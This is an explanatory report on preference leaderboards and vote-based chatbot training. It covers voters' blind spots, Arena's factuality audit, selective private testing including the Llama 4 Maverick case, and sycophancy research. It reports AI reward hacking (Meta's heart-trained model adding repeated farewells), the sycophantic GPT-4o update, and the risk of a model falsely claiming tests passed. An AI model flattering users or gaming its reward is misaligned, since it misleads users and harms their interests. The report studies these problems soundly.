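Tastes in style also vary. A table helps an answer slightly on average, yet the fitted model implies that 42% of users would prefer the same answer without one. About 46% dislike emojis, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. To estimate how much this variation matters, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and had a program choose among ten models' answers to each prompt. They compared its choices with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. When the program used only the prompt and the answers, its choices won a predicted 54%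 of votes. When it was also given each user's tastes, its choices won 65%, even though the models it chose had lower benchmark scores on average. Giving Gemini the user's tastes in advance worked about as well.

These are predictions from the fitted model, with no new votes, and the language models are more than a year old. But the predictions suggest that adapting style to each person would please users more than using the one style that wins the most votes.

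### Mistakes that voters miss

Voters are much better at rejecting a bad answer than at telling a good one from a perfect one. In Fradkin and colleagues' fit, an answer scored 10 for accuracy beats an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Being one standard deviation longer gives an answer a bigger advantage. If the two effects add, as the fit assumes, an answer scored 7 would win slightly more than half of the votes against one scored 10 that was one standard deviation shorter.

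The fit also implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but this figure is uncertain. It depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers, and it may partly reflect mistakes by the language model that scored the answers.

Maths questions offer a clearer test, because they have right answers. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark the answers to Arena's maths prompts, and kept 2,143 pairs on which the models agreed. In 23% of those pairs only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to go wrong on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. In another 67% both were correct, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Half of the winning answers were notably concise and nearly half were notably detailed, so no single style explains these choices.

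People can miss mistakes in ordinary conversations too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 such conversations and found factual claims in 12 answers, 9 of which had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the examples show how much a vote's value as evidence depends on what the voter already knows.

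Asking people to judge accuracy separately may not help much. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

### Arena's factuality audit

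In July 2026 Arena began checking facts itself instead of relying on voters to notice errors. It draws contests at random, breaks each answer into claims, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would check a claim about the US president's age, but not that the president is doing a good job. A system of AI search agents looks up each claim and estimates the probability that it is true. Arena then adjusts the estimates using a set of claims it has already verified.

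The audit covered more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 Text Arena contests. In 76% of those contests, at least one answer contained a checkable claim. Models made an average of 5 such claims per answer, and 87% were true, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. They did best on maths and worst on legal and government questions.

Arena also checked more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 contests on Search Arena, where models can look things up. There, 89% of claims were true, but answers contained nearly twice as many claims as on the other board, so the average answer had more false ones. People ask different questions on the two boards, so this doesn't show that searching makes answers worse.

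Across models, voters' preferences had only a weak positive correlation with factuality. Arena points out that a refusal contains no false claims but rarely wins votes, while a long answer full of facts can win votes and still contain errors.

This is compatible with Fradkin and colleagues' finding that accuracy matters most to voters, because they compared individual answers, whereas Arena compared models. In their data, differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Voters can therefore vote against bad answers even if the resulting ranking doesn't put the most accurate model first.

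Arena combines votes and facts in a single Bradley-Terry fit. Each audited contest gets a factual result between 0 and 1,

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B)/τ)),

where q_A and q_B are the average probabilities that the claims in each answer are true. The constant τ makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. The fit then finds the ratings R that minimise

L(R) = (1 − w) L_votes(R) + w L_facts(R),

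plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. L_votes measures how badly the ratings fit the votes, L_facts measures how badly they fit the factual results, and w is the weight on factuality, which Arena sets at 25%.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties on facts when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. An answer with no checkable claims therefore cannot lose on facts, and only the votes discourage models from avoiding such claims.

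Visitors to Arena can switch on a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, but the standard ranking still uses votes alone. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), giving accuracy a weight of 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. Arena describes its checking as "very pedantic". With a weight of 100%, a helpful answer that was 90% true would lose to a nearly empty one that was entirely true.

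As the factuality weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Most open models also fall, though some from Mistral and Tencent do not.

Preference ratings have risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI has also improved steadily on factuality. In July 2026, Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, and Anthropic's most factual Opus model before Opus 4.8 was Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One would expect this pattern if developers had optimised for votes more than for truth, but the audit can't establish the cause.

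Arena contrasts the audit with style control, which is used partly out of worry that a polished answer can hide mistakes. Arena argues that communicating well is a legitimate part of a chatbot's job, so it is better to measure mistakes directly than to correct for style. This is convincing for factual errors, because the audit can distinguish a long, accurate answer from a long, wrong one and style control can't. But the audit doesn't detect padding or flattery, since neither has to contain a false claim.

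The audit also relies on an automated checker that treats credible websites as the standard of truth. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found wrong statistics that even reputable sources sometimes repeat, and a search agent might well accept them. The checker doesn't test claims that the web can't settle, so the audit would miss, for example, a model's false statement that it had run all the tests and they had passed.

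Another problem with averaging is that a trivial claim counts as much as one that decides the whole answer. A chatbot that wrongly tells a translator she can deduct the cost of her home office could offset the error in its average by adding easy, true statements about tax.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters choose to visit the site and then choose whether to vote, so they are not a random sample of people who use AI. In Jung and colleagues' data, about 30% of the prompts were about software or AI. More than 1,000 were plain greetings such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those contests. Another 205 were the popular test question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Most visits are also brief. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that around 70% of votes were the first in their session.

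The mix of prompts affects the ranking because models have different strengths. None of the eight Claude models in Jung and colleagues' data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths. A company that wants a model to clean up its sales records could easily choose the wrong one by relying on the overall ranking.

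Voters' political views could also affect results. Jung and colleagues looked at contests on disputed political or historical questions in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of 81 decisive contests, a margin that chance could easily explain. There is little evidence so far that voters as a whole reward or punish taking sides, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

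The French government runs an arena with rather different users. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a free site that opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts are in French. The largest topics are science and technology (18%) and education (14%). Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Since November 2025 the site has published a Bradley-Terry ranking based on votes and on users' reactions to single messages.

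The site needs no account and doesn't record users' age, education or profession. This protects privacy, but nobody can weight the votes to match the French population or tell whether a result comes mainly from students' votes. Termignon and colleagues also expect the data to underrepresent professional work, because people hesitate to enter confidential material on a site that publishes their prompts.

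compar:IA shares some of Arena's problems despite its different public. Its visitors tend to be interested in AI already, and may write short questions to test the models instead of bringing real tasks.

### Rising standards

Even the same voters can judge the same models differently over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this on 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only pairs in which neither model had changed, because each was either a dated version that its developer had fixed or an open model with fixed weights. The study looked at how often people pressed "both are bad", using the regression

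both bad = α_pair + β × months + error.

Each pair has its own baseline, α_pair, so the trend β reflects only changes in how people judged the same two models. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. All fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years received a larger share of these votes in the second year, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

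Harder questions don't seem to explain this, because the rise was still 1.63 points a month after controls for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. A change in who voted wasn't the only cause either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the study could follow for at least a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from the start.

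Over seven months in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points for the same pairs of models. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This is reassuring for rankings, which depend on relative judgements.

The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet people rejected both answers about as often as before. A developer who compares a model's approval rate with last year's could mistake rising standards for a decline in quality.

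Keeping some old models in the evaluation helps separate the two. The study used votes on other models to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it for 18 unchanged models, which cut their average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or more slowly since then. The data also can't show whether voters came to expect more or read more carefully. The study identified voters by network address, so some votes it attributed to one person may have come from different people sharing a connection.

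### Whether people do better with what they prefer

The most direct way to test a preference is to see whether people get more done with the answers they like. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, those with the larger CodeLlama model were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller CodeLlama were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

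Users worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. In the chat groups, the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on a standard coding benchmark, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were 8% faster, and that difference in speed could be due to chance.

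The programmers' preferences didn't follow the same order. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, and rated the larger model less helpful. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence against preferences. The mismatch comes mostly from one model, the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be chance, and accepting a suggestion isn't the same as voting between two answers. Whether programmers kept the suggestions they had accepted was more informative. They kept those from the larger CodeLlama more often than those from the smaller one, which matches the difference in speed.

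In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested pairwise votes more closely. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then had to follow one of the two, assigned at random. From 4,388 attempts, the researchers estimated which plan led to faster and more accurate work, allowing for differences in skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, which is not clearly better than chance with 300 questions in total.

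Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the estimates of which one helped more are noisy, and even a perfect judge would not have matched them all. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, people were about as fast and accurate when they happened to get the plan they had chosen as when they got the other one. Personal taste therefore doesn't explain the result, since people were no better at picking what helped them individually.

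Some of the bad choices show why plans are hard to judge in advance. For a question about a film director's notable works, people preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films", but the search it suggested led several of them to an irrelevant page. Participants also tended to prefer shorter plans, perhaps because they looked like less work, whereas Arena voters usually prefer long answers. Maths and trivia are unusually easy to score, and people might judge advice better in fields they know well.

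Users sometimes know the drawbacks of what they prefer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared programmers who used coding agents with programmers who used chatbots. Users found the agent more helpful and simpler, but recognised that they understood less with it. They still preferred it to the chatbot, although most liked the option of switching between the two. A vote for the agent would have accurately reflected their wishes, but a developer could not have learned from it how much understanding they had lost.

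## Private testing and selective reporting on public leaderboards

A developer can raise its rank on a preference leaderboard without making a better model. It can test several versions under code names and release the one with the highest rating. The other scores stay private, so the public can't tell whether the published rating was the only result or the best of many.

### The best of several variants

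Suppose a developer tests ten variants that voters like equally, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, which takes about 5,000 votes. The highest-rated of the ten will on average look about 8 points stronger than it is. The average gain is

gain = e_N × s,

where s is the standard error and e_N is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so going from 10 variants to 27 adds only 2 points. The number of votes matters more. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points and the best of 27 would look 22 points too strong.

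Variants usually differ in how well they suit voters, because the developer has changed the training data or the rewards. Picking the best one then brings a larger gain, because their ratings vary more. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has one of 5, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11. By the formula for noisy scores given earlier, four-fifths of the winner's lead is real. The table shows the average lead of the best variant over the average variant, in rating points.

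| Variants tested | Lead if all are equal (all luck) | Lead if they differ | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 27 | 10 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 50 | 11 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

When a developer tests several variants and chooses the highest-rated one, that variant's lead is partly luck and partly a real preference among voters. New votes remove the luck but not the preference, which may be for the variant's accuracy or its style. Choosing the highest-rated variant also favours developers who test more. A company whose variants are on average 10 points weaker than a rival's could test 27 of them and end up about 8 points ahead if the rival tested only one.

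### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that it was not the model Meta had released.

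Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

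LMArena then tested the version people could download. According to TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A fall of 30 places is far too large to be explained by chance differences between similar variants. Meta had made a version that voters liked much more, and advertised that version's rating alongside the release of a different model.

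The released model did fairly well by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index of benchmark results. But a company that chose it because of the second place on Arena would have received a different model from the one that earned that ranking. LMArena promised to change its policy to prevent this from happening again.

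### The audit of private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined Arena's treatment of 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million contests. The study came from Cohere and several universities and research institutes. The paper discloses that Cohere had its own language models competing on the leaderboard, and that it began investigating after one of them seemed to appear in too few contests.

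To find private models, the team ran a script on Arena between January and March 2025 that asked anonymous models who they were. In 5,864 contests, it identified 64 private models, including 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. It found 16 more from Meta on the image-understanding leaderboard. These are observed counts, but models can be wrong about who made them, and the team couldn't trace another 14 to a developer.

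The paper called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that larger companies submitted more models because they made more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the paper, however, Cohere had never tested privately before this study and entered variants to measure the effect.

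Both accounts can be true if Arena accepted everyone who asked but many developers didn't know they could ask. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only after complaining to Arena in November 2024.

Equal access would still leave some scores hidden. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. He suggested a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

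### How much private testing adds

The paper's most disputed number, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation that used no Arena votes. The team drew each variant's true rating from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. Arena correctly objected that the result depended entirely on the spread the team had chosen. A 100-point gain from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, whereas only 45 points separated first place from 30th in November 2026. The paper is also inconsistent, since an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation.

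Arena ran its own simulation using real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simulation treated the 50 variants as identical, so the gain came only from luck. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that real differences between variants are "not a problem", because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

In response, the paper's appendix calculates the gain for both cases. For 50 identical variants, it gives 17.7 points, fairly close to Arena's figure. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, it gives about 56 points, most of which remain however many votes are collected. The appendix uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for this few variants. The exact averages are about 14 and 47 points, and about 43 of the 47 reflect a real difference in appeal.

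The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about what a leaderboard is for. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know how much people like the version on offer, and Arena's position is sound for that purpose. Someone using the ranking to judge which company makes better models needs to know how many attempts each company had. A developer using votes as a proxy for user value should worry more about the 43 points than about luck, because fresh votes correct only for luck.

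The team also tested real models. It entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena complained that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which were about ±27 and ±20 points. Noise could be expected to produce a 17-point gap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved above those four models, at least until more votes arrived. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If their intervals were similar, some of that difference was probably real.

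### Unequal exposure and unequal data

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers often has to request data from Arena, which shares only 20% of that model's contests. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

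*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while the 41 models with fully open-source licences had together received 8.8%. Arena objected that its own statistics put the share for open models at 40.9%, and that the 8.8% left out downloadable models with more restrictive licences, such as Llama. The paper counts those 83 models separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total for open models to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure. Open models made up about half of those in the study but received less than two-fifths of the data.

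Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the contests the team sampled, while the peak for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. These peaks come from samples of only 100 to 200 contests a day, so the typical gap was smaller. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

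Arena had also almost stopped showing many older models. The team counted 205 that averaged ten or fewer contests over seven weeks, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of restricted-licence open models and 89% of fully open-source ones were inactive or officially retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

The paper argues that retiring models can distort the ranking when visitors' requests change, because a retired model's rating reflects only the old requests. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The simulation also used invented win rates, one of which was 90% on the first task and 20% on the second. It shows that the problem is possible, but not that it has affected Arena's ranking much.

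### Training on Arena data

To find out how much training on Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the training was otherwise identical. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

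| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. The paper describes this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned what does well on Arena without getting better in general.

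Part of the explanation may be that Arena users repeat prompts. Among nearly 200,000 single-message conversations that Cohere's models received through Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain among human voters. This is correct, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* changed its wording in the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract now reports the gain on ArenaHard instead of on "the arena distribution". It also no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it keeps the central claims about private testing, unequal data and overfitting. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues also keep these claims, along with the test of real Aya models.

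The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that the data helps. Training on real conversations could make a model better at answering people in general, and a multiple-choice test would not show that improvement. A stronger experiment would have compared the three models on requests from people who don't use Arena. If the gain had disappeared on those requests, it would have been specific to Arena.

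### The rules now

Arena first planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously, it has labelled the model's score preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from 30 April 2026 and doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

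If Arena combines new votes with the old ones, the effect of luck on a variant's score shrinks. A variant overrated by 10 points after 3,000 votes would be overrated by 5 points after 6,000 votes and by 1 point after 30,000. Counting only votes cast after release would remove this error immediately. Arena can restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from that month onwards.

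The policy also covers cases like Maverick. Arena can publish a model's score up to two weeks before its general release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted one of them.

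| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded or beaten by cheaper ones, with no quotas |
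| Choose the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

At least 20% of contests must now be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a private model. Willison had asked for the number of variants behind a score to be published, but the policy doesn't require this. Arena defends private testing in its *FAQ* by pointing out that companies test many variations before a release anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public a say in which one is released. This is a good argument for private testing, but it doesn't justify keeping the scores secret after the release.

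### Arena's customers

Arena has a financial interest in how much developers test. It launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and its annualised run rate passed $30 million that December and reached $100 million in June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the run rate isn't guaranteed yearly income. The company's January press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all compete on its public leaderboards, among the organisations using its evaluations to improve their models.

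Sacra, an investment research company, warns in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of favouring paying customers could damage trust in the leaderboard. A strict limit on private variants might reduce Arena's revenue, since developers pay for evaluation before release.

Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* sets out the defence that only anonymous votes count and that paid tests use the same system as the public ranking. Voters can't favour a customer if they don't know which model is whose. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay neutral, because its evaluations would be worth much less if people thought companies could buy a better rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not accuse Arena of selling ranks, and the unequal testing it described began before the paid service existed.

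Arena hides model names from voters to keep each contest fair, but its staff still decide how many variants a company can test, how often a model appears and when a score stops being preliminary. The audit found that Arena had removed private contests from the votes it releases, so outsiders can't use those votes to count private variants.

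## Training a chatbot on its users' votes

A company with its own chatbot can collect votes without using Arena. It can show users two answers and ask which they prefer, or let them press thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. It can then train a reward model to predict those reactions, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From a heart to a reward

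Meta's researchers have described the whole process in a live product. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then took four steps:

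1. They collected a million answers with the conversations that led up to them, and labelled each answer by whether it had received a heart. They included extra examples with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a small language model on this data to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart.
3. They had a larger model write four answers to each prompt, and trained it towards the one with the highest score. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed fixed, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
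4. They randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, as intended. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness score fell, but it is also a proxy, because it comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices.

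The last column shows reward hacking. People often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight sometimes responded to gibberish with repeated farewells.

The reward model had looked very reliable before this, because its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, which matters more for user value than whether the chatbot says goodbye slightly more often.

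### How a small taste for agreement grows

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model either agrees or corrects it. If voters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model will score it higher by Δ = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. If answers differ only in whether they agree, then

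odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ).

When voters prefer agreement by only 55 to 45, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 41% of the time at β = 5, 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20.

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect, because it keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. If agreement always scores slightly higher, the method picks an agreeing answer whenever the candidates include one. With 16 candidates from the same model, it would pick an agreeing answer 97% of the time.

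Real answers differ in many other ways, and a clear correction can outscore a clumsy agreement. To measure how often agreement scores higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

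Optimising for votes therefore doesn't push a model towards agreement on every question. It also has little effect where the model already almost never agrees with the mistake, since there are few agreeing answers to reinforce. But a developer looking only at the average reward would not see that the model was getting worse on a third of such questions.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Arena and chatbot companies usually collect votes this way. The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

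### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. OpenAI's account includes no results for the same update without the new reward, so it is hard to know how much of the problem the thumbs data caused.

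OpenAI's fixed test sets and small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers were uneasy, but the concern in hands-on testing was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it.

OpenAI began the launch on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday these problems had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

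In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This helps to explain why the trial failed as a check, since the trial and the new reward both relied heavily on immediate approval and so could miss the same problems.

OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

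### "Local user preference optimization"

OpenAI had relied on votes well before that update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), described how the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT was showing users these pairs millions of times a day. People involved in the training said OpenAI's internal name for the method was "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

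According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on Arena. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and reached the top of the leaderboard. One person described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump", though the article gives no figure. Engineers kept using the votes to train later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

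Arena's result was weak independent confirmation because OpenAI had trained the model on much the same kind of choice that Arena's visitors make. But the flat science scores don't prove that users gained nothing. Many people want help with an email, and a test of scientific reasoning would not detect whether the model writes better emails.

The rise in daily users is also ambiguous, because people may return to a product that doesn't do them good. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

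The most serious allegations concern people who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations with GPT-4o. The Journal reported that families had sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. Some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen such illness by telling people what they want to hear. Others, including OpenAI, say it is still unclear how much AI contributes.

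### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Several experiments have tested this directly. The best known is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* adds a third experiment to an October 2025 version. They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In a set of personal disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

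They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with the other group, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

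Cheng and colleagues also wanted to include a neutral chatbot in this comparison, but left it out because people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

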